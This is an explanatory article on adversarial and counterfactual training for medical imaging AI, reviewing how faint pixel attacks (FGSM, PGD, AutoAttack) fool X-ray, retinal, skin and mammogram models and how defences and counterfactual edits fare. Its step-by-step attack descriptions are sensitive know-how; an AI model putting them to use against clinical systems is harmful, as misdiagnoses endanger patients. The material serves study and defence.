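# Counterfactual and adversarial training of medical AI models, and what it does for safety in critical cases

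## What are adversarial and counterfactual examples in medicine?

Adversarial and counterfactual examples are deliberately altered medical inputs, such as scans, clinical notes or tables of vital signs. An adversarial example contains a slight change, usually calculated by an algorithm, that makes an AI model err even though the correct answer stays the same. A counterfactual example changes one chosen fact in a real case, keeps the rest, and is paired with the correct answer for the altered case. Researchers use both to find out what a model's answers depend on, and they train models on both in the hope of making them safer. "Counterfactual adversarial training" is not the name of a standard method in medicine, so readers have to check what the researchers in each study altered and which answer they attached to it.

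Take a chest X-ray with a small nodule in one lung, a spot that may be a tumour, and a model whose task is to answer whether a nodule is present. Someone could alter the image in these ways:

| Alteration | Correct answer | Typical model error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise too faint to see | Nodule present (unchanged) | The answer flips to "no nodule" |
| Contrast and grain of another make of scanner | Nodule present (unchanged) | The answer shifts with the scanner |
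| Nodule painted over with healthy-looking lung | No nodule (changed) | The answer stays "nodule present" |

The noisy X-ray is an adversarial example. The other two are counterfactual examples, and the scanner version keeps its original label.

Faint noise has long caused errors in medical image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), researchers built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, melanoma and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can be fatal) and successfully attacked all of them, using both changes that people cannot see and conspicuous patches. According to *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), an attacker can control the diagnosis on these kinds of images at will. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, a survey, describes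 a single noise pattern that can be reused across patients, with a success rate above 80%.

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) changed pixels by at most about 2% of their range, and a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. The classifier had detected all 50 COVID-19 patients in the test set, but detected only 36 after the change. These figures are rough, because the test set held only 150 images and accuracy was slightly higher (64.0%) at double the noise. Whether the changes are visible depends on the attack and the amount of noise. In the sample X-rays of *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), two standard methods left visible grain.

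Images can differ between scanners without an attacker altering them. *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) lists scanner characteristics and tissue staining among the variations that a model must learn to ignore to work on new slides.

The nearest evidence on the painted-over nodule comes from vision-language models, which answer questions in text about an image. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) erased findings from medical images with an inpainting tool, which fills a region with plausible surroundings. Nine leading models still reported 41% to 62% of the erased findings. The editing may account for some of these reports, since two trainee physicians who did not know which images had been edited also called a finding present in 54.7% of their readings of erased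 images. But in colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings support the erasure, the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

### Terms for training and testing

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as an X-ray, into an output, such as the probability of a nodule. The label is the answer that a dataset records as correct for a case. The loss measures how far the output is from the label, and training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the loss.

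An attacker can reverse this procedure by holding the model fixed and adjusting the image to increase the loss. The simplest version, which Gabriel and Yusuf used, moves each pixel by one step of size ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any input value. Adversarial training generates such images against the model as it learns and trains it to keep the original answer. Counterfactual training uses counterfactual examples and aims to make the model's answer follow the altered fact when, and only when, that fact matters.

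Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test cases. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget, and the figure is hard to interpret without both details. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 matches random guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

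A model reports a finding when its score is above a set value, called the answer threshold. Raising the threshold increases specificity and lowers sensitivity, but does not change the AUROC. So a model that reports fewer erased nodules after training may have become better at detecting nodules, or it may just answer "no" more often, in which case it will also miss more real ones.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being medically relevant. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can score well by recognising the portable machine. A distribution shift is a difference between the patients, equipment or practice a model was trained on and those where it is used. Such a shift often exposes a shortcut. For instance, if the next hospital uses portable machines for everyone, the machine no longer helps identify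 the sickest patients.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Besides the edited training case, "counterfactual" has two other uses in medical AI.

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have flipped a model's prediction. *Robust multi-task feature selection with counterfactual explanation for schizophrenia identification* gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with a credit score of 600 but would have approved it at 700. A clinical equivalent would be "had this shadow been half the size, the model would have predicted 'no pneumonia'". The explanation describes the model's behaviour and doesn't provide a correct answer, so the model may still be wrong about the patient. Counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples in that both are found by searching for a small change that flips the output, but an explanation is useful only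 if a doctor could recognise the change.

The other use is causal inference about what would have happened to this patient had something been different. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, applied it to diagnosis. Conventional diagnostic software ranks diseases by P(D | E), the probability of disease D given the evidence E. Their example of how this goes wrong is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients and so ranks high, although it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms; angina is a better diagnosis. They proposed ranking each disease by how many of the patient's symptoms one would expect to disappear on curing it:

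expected disablement of D = Σ |S₊ \ S′₊| × P(S′ | E, do(D = false))

Here S₊ is the set of symptoms the patient has, S′ is a possible state of the symptoms after the imagined cure, S′₊ is the set of symptoms still present in that state, and "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. The sum runs over all possible states S′. A related measure, expected sufficiency, counts the symptoms that would persist if every other cause were removed.

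The test used 1,671 written case descriptions and 44 doctors. The doctors listed the true disease in 71.40% of their cases on average. With lists of the same length, the conventional ranking included it in 72.52% of cases, and the two counterfactual rankings in 77.26% and 77.22%. All three rankings used the same network of diseases and symptoms, whose probabilities came from doctors and epidemiological data, so the gain came entirely from changing how the diseases were ranked. The study didn't train a model on altered cases, so it belongs to the history of counterfactual reasoning in medicine but provides no evidence about counterfactual training. It also tested only written cases, and all its authors worked for the company Babylon Health, which the journal's record first omitted and Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) corrected in *Author Correction*.

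### Two opposite failures

The errors in the table of X-ray alterations are of two opposite kinds: reacting to what should not matter, and not reacting to what should. Jacobsen, Behrmann and Papernot (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, called inputs that produce the first "perturbation-based" and inputs that produce the second "invariance-based" adversarial examples, though "adversarial example" on its own usually means the perturbation-based kind. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give formal definitions. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, O(x) for the true answer, and x* for an altered input within the budget ε of x. Then, starting from an input that the model gets right:

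- excessive sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x);
- excessive invariance: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x).

The same model can be too sensitive to some changes in an image and not sensitive enough to others. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept a yes-or-no question fixed and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. Four of their eight systems made real use of the image. When the new X-ray had the same correct answer, these four kept 74% to 82% of their correct answers. Roughly a fifth to a quarter therefore changed without a good reason, though some may have changed because the second patient was a harder case. When the new X-ray had the opposite correct answer, all the answers should have changed, but only 48% to 60% did.

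A fifth system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question. Neither adding noise nor replacing the X-ray with a photograph of a cat changed its correct answers, so it has no fault by the first definition. But its balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 50%, the score for any system that always gives the same answer.

A model can easily be stable if it does not also have to be responsive, and adversarial training trains only for stability. Whether it leaves the second failure alone or makes it worse depends on which changes fall inside the budget. As an illustration, in a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, noise that shifts every pixel by 0.02 is hard to see, while painting out a nodule of 10 by 10 pixels might shift each of those pixels by 0.3. If the budget caps the change to any single pixel at 0.02, erasing the nodule falls far outside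 it, and adversarial training does not address whether the model responds to nodules. But researchers also measure a change by its overall (Euclidean) size, the square root of the summed squares. On that measure the noise has size 0.02 × 224 ≈ 4.5, and erasing the nodule has size 0.3 × 10 = 3, so a model trained to ignore every change up to 4.5 is also trained to ignore the nodule's disappearance. Even under the single-pixel cap, a finding whose contrast with its surroundings is below 0.02 would fall inside the budget.

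Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this damage on images of handwritten digits. They altered digits within a budget until human readers saw a different digit, such as a 5 instead of a 3, and then checked whether models changed their answers too. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, an undefended model agreed with the readers' new answer on 33% of the successfully altered digits, while a model adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. Another defence had a mathematical proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12% of 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same even where it should have changed.

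These budgets are more than ten times the one in Gabriel and Yusuf's X-ray experiment, and they were tested on images of digits rather than lungs. But Tramèr and colleagues also found extra invariance in models trained with budgets below 0.1. They argue that, under the Euclidean measure, the problem must arise for any images that contain small objects, and many lesions are small. The trade-off is therefore something to expect and test for in medical images, though the digit experiments don't show how large it is there.

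If every training image with an erased lesion is labelled "absent", a model can also learn to detect traces of editing and predict "absent" whenever they appear. To counter this, Gurram added control images, in which the same tool fills a patch of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. Without these controls, the model wrongly classified 43% of intact lesions as absent when the image had been edited with a tool not used in training. Adding the controls reduced this to between 16% and 23%.

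### Critical cases and clinical safety

A critical case is a patient whose condition can cause death or lasting harm if staff recognise it late or miss it. Richens and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of patients with serious conditions are misdiagnosed in primary care and that one in three of those errors causes serious harm, which would mean serious harm to about one such patient in fifteen.

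These patients are easy to miss in an average. Gurram's model, trained on counterfactual examples, still reported only 9.6% of erased findings, compared with 41% or more for the leading commercial models. But on X-rays from a new source, it missed all 48 pneumothoraxes. Gurram traced the failure to two stages of training. The first included only four images with a pneumothorax, and a later one made the model more reluctant to report findings.

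Robustness describes how a model performs on a stated test, such as its accuracy on a particular set of images under a particular attack and attack budget. Clinical safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to patients when staff use the model in real care, so it also depends on how staff respond to the model's output. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* counts behaviour under adversarial images as one of the critical measures of an AI tool's safety, which is fair as long as it is not treated as the only one.

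A model's vulnerability to adversarial examples does not establish that it fails in ordinary clinical use or harms patients. Gabriel and Yusuf point out that image compression and scanner calibration alter pixels by amounts similar to their attack, and infer that clinical systems may already be failing in this way. Their experiment does not show this, because the attack uses the model's own loss to choose a harmful direction for each pixel, and accidental noise of the same size does not. Testing the inference would require measuring the model's accuracy on compressed and recalibrated images. Even then, harm to patients would also depend on how the model is used. A robust model can harm patients if its alarms come so often that nurses stop answering them, while a fragile one may do little damage in a department where a radiologist reads every film first.

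## How does adversarial training work, and what has it gained on medical images?

Adversarial training adjusts a model to do well on the worst slightly altered copy of each image that an attack can produce. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the aim as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

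- x is an image, y is its label, and E is the average over all such pairs.
- θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and f(x + δ; θ) is its output for the altered image.
- δ is the alteration, with one value per pixel. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of these values, ignoring plus and minus signs, so the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel may change by more than the perturbation budget.
- L is the loss.

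The inner part of the formula is the attack, which holds the model fixed and searches for the δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which searches for the θ that makes this worst loss as small as possible. The label y stays the same throughout, on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the true diagnosis.

### One step, worked through by hand

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack behind the chest X-ray experiment by Gabriel and Yusuf. Its formula is

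x* = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

where ∇ₓL, the gradient, lists how quickly the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, not its size.

A simple model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts that score into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, both by the full 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0. A patient's score of +0.8 would drop to −0.2, and the probability of disease would fall from about 0.69 to 0.45. If the threshold for reporting disease is 0.5, the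 model now misses the disease.

If random noise of the same size moves each pixel up or down by 0.01, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attack causes. The attack works because its changes are coordinated across many pixels. Dong and colleagues trace this explanation to early work which proposed that neural networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough over short distances for coordinated changes to add up in the same way.

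### Several steps, and the training loop

In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one big step can overshoot. In Dong and colleagues' tests on photographs of the retina sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease, FGSM cut an undefended model's accuracy to 9.2% with a budget of 4/255, but only to 20.4% with a budget of 8/255. (Standard images store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows a change of eight steps, about 3% of the range.) The larger budget permits every change the smaller one does, so the attack was weaker only because FGSM used the larger budget badly.

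Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the budget better by taking small steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current version of the image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

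In the same test, PGD left the undefended model with 0.4% accuracy at 4/255 and none at 8/255.

The training loop runs this attack inside every update. It takes a batch of images, attacks each one with the model frozen, computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjusts the model to lower that loss. Then it attacks the next batch from scratch, because images that fooled the model before the update may no longer do so.

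Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes roughly eleven gradient computations per update instead of one. Stronger attacks take even longer. On the retinal photographs, Dong and colleagues measured 0.6 seconds for FGSM, 22.6 seconds for PGD, and 738.6 seconds for AutoAttack, a set of attacks that researchers use for demanding tests. So researchers mostly train against PGD and use stronger attacks, if at all, only for the final evaluation.

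### What the training gained

Xu, Zhang and colleagues attacked models for melanoma, diabetic eye disease and 14 chest diseases, then retrained all three (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, 2021). Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues compared networks of different sizes on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans (*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, 2022). Dong and colleagues tested five training methods against the same set of attacks. Hao, Arefan and colleagues used 9,548 mammograms from two sources (*Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, 2024).

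The table compares ordinary training with standard adversarial training. All the attacks are PGD, percentages are accuracy, and decimals are AUROC.

| Study and task | Test budget ε | Clean images: ordinary → adversarial training | Attacked images: ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, melanoma | 4/255 | 87.5% → no figure | 0.0% → 80.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, diabetic eye disease | 4/255 | 89.0% → no figure | 0.0% → 25.0% |
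| Rodriguez and colleagues, chest X-rays (50-layer network) | 10, on their own scale | 96.9% → 89.9% | about 1% → 61.1% |
| Dong and colleagues, diabetic eye disease (two classes) | 8/255 | 71.3% → 58.8% | 0.0% → 43.3% |
| Dong and colleagues, skin lesions (two classes) | 8/255 | 64.9% → 61.2% | 12.8% → 35.1% |
| Dong and colleagues, 14 chest diseases | 8/255 | 0.710 → 0.714 | 0.117 → 0.355 |
| Hao and colleagues, mammograms from one institution | 0.0001 | 0.692 → 0.617 | 0.588 → 0.569 |
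| Hao and colleagues, Chinese mammograms | 0.0001 | 0.649 → 0.455 | 0.415 → 0.437 |

In most rows, accuracy under attack rises a great deal, often from zero, but it can still end up too low to be useful. On a two-class task, a model that gives the more common answer to every image scores at least 50%, attacked or not. None of the five methods that Dong and colleagues tested reached 50% under PGD at 8/255 on either two-class task. The chest X-ray result is similarly poor. Its AUROC of 0.355 means that the attacked model ranks a patient with the disease below one without it nearly two times in three.

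The gains look better when the attack changes each pixel only slightly. A change of one brightness step per pixel cut the undefended two-class eye model's accuracy from 71.3% to 21.3%, while the adversarially trained model kept 57.5%, almost all of its clean accuracy. The trained model also held up well against an attacker with no access to it, which is arguably the more realistic threat in a hospital. When Dong and colleagues used adversarial images built on a different network, with changes of eight brightness steps (8/255), the undefended eye model fell to 10.4% and the trained one only to 55.8%.

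Xu and colleagues' melanoma result is the most impressive in the table and also the most suspect. When four in five lesions are benign, a model that always answered "benign" would score 80% under any attack. Xu and colleagues also tested their models on 14 everyday disturbances, such as blur, rotation and changes in brightness, and counted how often the answer flipped from one frame to the next. With their own variant of adversarial training, which varies the budget and the number of steps from batch to batch, the flip rate fell from 9.52% to 0.0% for melanoma and from 12.36% to 0.0% for eye disease. They interpret this as robustness, but a model that always gives the same answer would also have a flip rate of 0%. Without clean accuracy or sensitivity for the retrained models, readers cannot tell whether the models became robust or simply stopped varying their answers.

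The clearest gains came in segmentation, where a model outlines a structure instead of naming a disease. Dong and colleagues scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. An attack at 8/255 cut an ordinary model's score for lungs on chest X-rays from 0.988 to 0.350. The adversarially trained model scored 0.981 on clean images and 0.887 under the same attack. For skin lesions, adversarial training raised the score under attack from 0.255 to 0.700 and lowered the score on clean images from 0.883 to 0.867. A plausible reason is that the edge of a lung is a large, high-contrast feature, which a change of eight brightness steps cannot hide.

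Network size also affects robustness, but not in a consistent direction. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests without adversarial training, a five-layer network kept 88.4% accuracy on attacked chest X-rays (ε = 1 on their scale), while a 50-layer network kept 0.8%. They recommend that hospitals without the expertise to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs adequately. After adversarial training, an eight-layer network still did better than the 50-layer one on chest X-rays but worse on retinal scans, and Dong and colleagues found a large network more robust than a small one on both of their tasks.

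### Does robustness cost clean accuracy?

Dong and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as slight. That fits their skin and segmentation results, but not their eye results, where clean accuracy fell from 71.3% to 58.8%. On a test set of 240 photographs, that means 30 more patients with a wrong answer, even without an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues found that clean accuracy on chest X-rays fell by seven percentage points for the 50-layer network and by more than twelve for a 32-layer one. Hao and colleagues found that standard adversarial training on the Chinese mammograms produced a model that ranked clean images worse than chance.

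The simple model with 10,000 pixels shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images. An attacker can lower the model's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, so adversarial training in effect penalizes that sum. If the model responds by relying on just 100 pixels with weights of 0.1, the sum falls to 10 and the attacker can lower the score by only 0.1. A score of +0.8 then drops to +0.7, which still means a probability of 0.67. This is an improvement if the pixels the model stopped using held the grain of a particular scanner, since it has dropped a shortcut. But if they held a faint haze spread across the lung, the model has lost real evidence of disease and becomes less accurate on clean images.

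In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument for deep networks. They show that, to a first approximation, adversarial training adds a penalty on the size of the gradient, which smooths the model's response to its input. Too much smoothing erases details that separate one disease from another.

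Han and colleagues' remedy changes batch normalisation, a standard network component that rescales signals using their average and spread. Clean and adversarial images produce different averages and spreads, so a single set of normalisation layers has to compromise between them. Han and colleagues gave the network two sets, one for each kind of image, and shared everything else. Each training update lowers the sum of two losses, one on clean images through the clean layers and one on attacked images through the adversarial layers. They generated the attacks in ten steps of 0.0025, with the total perturbation limited to 0.005.

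On two small datasets, of knee MRI and lung CT, standard adversarial training significantly reduced the AUROC. The reduction was smaller with 191,027 chest X-rays, and adversarial training with dual normalisation did not differ significantly from ordinary training in AUROC, sensitivity or specificity. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the model trained with dual normalisation came close to the ordinary one, but did slightly worse on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue.

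This is good evidence that adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on clean images, but it doesn't show that it never does. The test set from the original source held only 202 X-rays, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001, so a modest loss could easily have gone undetected. Pneumonia was an exception even there: the adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable, which the researchers attribute to its rarity, at 2.4% of the training data. Their perturbation budget was also about a sixth of the 8/255 that Dong and colleagues used. A model trained with a smaller budget learns to resist only smaller changes to the image, so the two groups may disagree partly because they trained for different levels of robustness. Dong and colleagues' own chest X-ray results are consistent with this. Halving the training budget from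 8/255 to 4/255 raised the clean AUROC from 0.714 to 0.736, above the 0.710 of ordinary training, and lowered the AUROC under the strongest attack from 0.355 to 0.304.

A more basic difficulty is that the dual model is two models that share most of their parts. Its clean accuracy comes from the clean layers and its robustness from the adversarial layers, so someone has to choose between them for each new X-ray without knowing whether the image has been tampered with. Hao and colleagues tried separate normalisation on mammograms and got AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.56 on both clean and attacked images, barely above chance, which they attribute to this problem. Their network and much smaller datasets may have contributed, so the result does not refute the X-ray findings, but it shows that the method does not transfer automatically.

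Hao and colleagues got better results by training on equal parts clean and adversarial images, with one set of layers for both. On the Chinese mammograms, this raised the AUROC from 0.649 to 0.678 on clean images and from 0.415 to 0.663 under attack. They then added a term to the loss that rewards features strongly correlated with the label, and reached 0.688 on clean images and 0.673 under attack. On the other dataset, this combination matched ordinary training on clean images (0.693 against 0.692) and scored 0.678 under attack. However, the attacks used for testing had a budget of only 0.0001, a hundredth of the training budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of one brightness step in a standard image. The results show that a tiny disturbance can break a mammogram model and that training can prevent this, but they provide little evidence about larger attacks.

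Han and colleagues found that adversarial training also improved saliency maps, a benefit unrelated to attackers. These maps mark the pixels with the most influence on the loss, and six radiologists rated from 0 to 5 how well each one pointed to the disease. For X-rays, the average rating rose from 0.57 with ordinary training to 2.20 with standard adversarial training and 2.69 with dual normalisation. Training on random noise helped less. In a separate comparison by one radiologist, its maps were rated 1.14 or 1.35, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. Adversarially trained models therefore seem to rely more on the diseased area, a property that also makes robust classifiers useful for generating counterfactual images. But a rating of 2 on this scale means a "doubtful" match and 3 a definite partial one, and Han and colleagues leave open whether such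 maps make diagnosis more accurate.

### Stronger and unfamiliar attacks

The inner part of the objective is to find the worst alteration within the budget. No one can compute that for a deep network, so training uses the alteration PGD finds in a few steps. A model can lower its training loss by becoming correct on every alteration within the budget, or by making harmful alterations hard for PGD to find, for instance by flattening the gradient near each image so that the attack has no direction to follow. The two look the same under PGD, but a better search reveals the difference.

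HAT, one of the methods in Dong and colleagues' comparison, shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. On the four-grade eye task, its clean accuracy was 46.7%, level with standard adversarial training. It scored 11.3% under PGD at 8/255 but only 1.7% under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent robustness was due to PGD's weakness as an attack. Standard adversarial training fell only from 30.0% to 28.3%, so its gains were modest but real. HAT did much better with a larger network on the same task, scoring 47.3% under PGD and 43.9% under AutoAttack, so robustness figures depend on the network as well as the attack.

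The number of attack steps matters for the same reason. Xu and colleagues tested their retrained models with four steps of PGD, while Dong and colleagues used twenty. Four steps were enough to reduce two undefended models' scores to zero, but a retrained model is harder to attack, so a search that stops early will make it look more robust than it is.

AutoAttack is a demanding but fixed set of attacks. An adapted attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and it is the fairest test of whether that defence works. The obvious adapted attack on dual normalisation would compute the gradient through the clean layers and send the altered image through them as well. Han and colleagues explain that these layers stay accurate because adversarial training does not over-smooth the loss there. If so, they probably also remain easier to attack, and a hospital that runs the clean layers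 to keep its accuracy may lose much of the protection. Testing this would take little more than rerunning PGD with a different setting.

Adversarial training only covers changes that move each pixel by a limited amount, so it offers no assurance about a conspicuous patch, which changes a few pixels a lot, or about a rotated image. It also offers none about new patient populations, though some robustness may carry over. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a model that matches chest X-rays to text descriptions, using one hospital dataset, and tested it on three others without further training. They conclude that the robustness generalises effectively, but for the best of three training methods, the AUROC under attack was 0.694 on one dataset, 0.541 on another and 0.505, which is chance level, on the third. The third dataset covers 192 findings, many of them rare.

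### Training for attacks and distribution shift together

Hospitals are more likely to meet a new scanner than an attacker, and Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, set out to handle both at once. Their method, RTDA, uses three versions of each training image: the original, a version with ordinary edits such as a change of contrast, and an adversarial version made with PGD. The loss has two parts:

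loss = L(adversarial version, y) + λ × (disagreement among the predictions for all three versions)

The disagreement term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each of the three lists of predicted probabilities with their average and is zero when the lists are identical. λ sets how much agreement counts relative to classifying the adversarial version correctly. An earlier method, RobustAugMix, has the same structure but computes the first part on the original image. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues computed it on the adversarial version instead because RobustAugMix traded robustness for accuracy on clean images.

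The study compared RTDA with six other training methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. It measured performance under shift with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. On X-rays, standard adversarial training was 3 to 5 points more accurate than RTDA under the stronger attacks but performed poorly when the contrast changed. RTDA was the only method that combined strong robustness with a low Brier score on both original and changed images, and it lost no accuracy on clean images. On mammograms, RTDA beat every other method under attack across most of the range of attack budgets, while standard adversarial training gained no more than about 5 points over ordinary training at most budgets. On ultrasound, RTDA stayed above 70% accuracy at the largest attack budget, where RobustAugMix fell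 to around 30%, but it lost some accuracy on clean images and handled contrast changes less well than RobustAugMix.

So a single model can gain some of both kinds of robustness, though it usually comes second at each. It is much less certain how much this would help with a real change of hospital. The tests used a simulated change of contrast, and RTDA's training included the same kind of change, whereas standard adversarial training did not. A new hospital differs in ways that nobody has listed in advance. The tests also used the same attack as the training, PGD, with 20 steps instead of 7. The 3,119 ultrasound images are frames from only 195 videos, and if frames from one video ended up in both the training and the test set, the scores would be too high for every method. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues plan to test other attacks and to validate the method in clinical practice.

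## How are counterfactual examples made and used in training?

Adversarial training keeps every label as it was. Counterfactual training also uses edits that change the diagnosis, so someone has to work out the correct answer for each altered case. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a fact about the case, such as whether a nodule is present or which machine took the X-ray.
2. Edit the case so that this fact changes and everything else stays the same.
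3. Attach the correct label, which changes if the edit removes the only nodule but not if it switches the machine.
4. Check that the edit worked, for example by showing a sample to doctors, and discard the failures.
5. Train the model on the original and edited cases together.

Counterfactual training relies on the assumption that each edit changed only the chosen fact and that the new label is right. A mislabelled copy counts the same in the loss as a real patient's record, so the model learns from bad edits as readily as from good ones.

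### The portable scanner in numbers

Suppose a training set contains 100 sick and 100 well patients, and that 90 of the sick but only 10 of the well were scanned on a portable machine. Of the 100 portable scans, 90 belong to sick patients, so the chance of illness given a portable scan is 0.9. A model that based its prediction only on the type of machine, and not on the lungs, would classify 180 of the 200 patients correctly.

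Now add a copy of each patient with the machine switched and the label kept:

| | Portable machine | Fixed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, original scans | 90 | 10 |
| Sick, edited copies | 10 | 90 |
| Well, original scans | 10 | 90 |
| Well, edited copies | 90 | 10 |

There are now 200 portable scans, 100 from sick patients and 100 from well ones. The chance of illness given a portable scan has fallen to 0.5, so the machine no longer helps predict the label.

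This can determine whether a model misses a sick patient. Suppose a sick patient's lungs have an appearance four times as common among the sick as among the well. The lungs alone give odds of disease of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. But in the original data, scans from a fixed machine are nine times as common among the well. If the patient was scanned on a fixed machine, a model that multiplies the two pieces of evidence gets odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. This is below an answer threshold of 0.5, so the model misses the disease. With the copies added, the type of machine no longer affects the estimate, and the probability returns to 0.8.

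Reweighting would also bring the figure down to 0.5 by counting each of the ten well patients with a portable scan, and each of the ten sick patients with a fixed scan, nine times. But the model would then depend heavily on the peculiarities of those 20 people, whereas editing gives it an image of every patient for both machines.

A model that ignores the machine may score lower at the original hospital, where the machine does predict illness. Choosing which facts a model should ignore is therefore a clinical judgement, and no algorithm can make it from the data alone.

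A faulty edit can give the model a new shortcut. In the same example, suppose the tool that makes portable scans look like fixed ones also smooths away faint disease in 30 of the 90 sick patients. The training set now has 130 healthy-looking scans from the fixed machine, and 30 of them (23%) are labeled "sick". None of the healthy-looking portable scans have that label. The machine therefore predicts the label again, but now the fixed machine is the one associated with "sick".

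### Ways of editing a case, and how they go wrong

Generative image models can redraw a whole image with one feature changed. Their typical error is to change other features too. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) attributes this error in generative adversarial networks, an older family of models, to the way they store information, which mixes patient attributes with camera type, image quality and lighting.

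The researchers used a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator, to add diabetic eye disease to photographs of healthy retinas and remove it from diseased ones. A penalty on the distance from the original photograph limited changes to the rest of the eye, but no setting was ideal. With the penalty at 0.7, 27% of the edits meant to make a diseased eye healthy failed to change the classifier's answer, compared with 14% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.3. At 0.2, the lesions disappeared in all but extreme cases, but the blood vessels also changed heavily. The researchers settled on 0.5. Even a successful edit could leave traces of mild disease, because their classifier counted mild disease as normal.

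Severe disease was even harder to generate. The main training set held 38,502 photographs of healthy eyes but only 238 of severe disease and 242 of proliferative disease, the most advanced stage. Even with about 1,500 advanced cases from other sources, edits towards these two stages mostly added a few scattered haemorrhages, and the classifier gave the intended stage a probability below 0.25. This is a serious limitation for critical cases, because the generator has learned least about the rare conditions for which a model most needs extra examples.

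Inpainting can leave a telltale texture, which is why Gurram used control images. It also repaints only a marked region, so it can leave evidence of the disease elsewhere in the image. For example, if a tumour blocks an airway, the lung beyond it may collapse, and the collapsed lung stays in the image after the tumour is painted over. A model trained on this image with the label "no tumour" learns to ignore a real sign of a tumour.

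For tables of vital signs and laboratory results, a simple rule can change a value directly, but this can produce a physically impossible record. For example, if systolic blood pressure is lowered from 120 to 80 while the mean pressure stays at 95, the record is impossible because the mean cannot exceed the systolic value. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, acknowledge a version of this problem in their own method, which sets limits for each feature separately although features such as age and education are related. Labelling the changed record is also difficult. If the original patient died, nobody observed whether the same patient would have died with a different blood pressure, so the new label has to come from a clinical rule or an expert's judgement.

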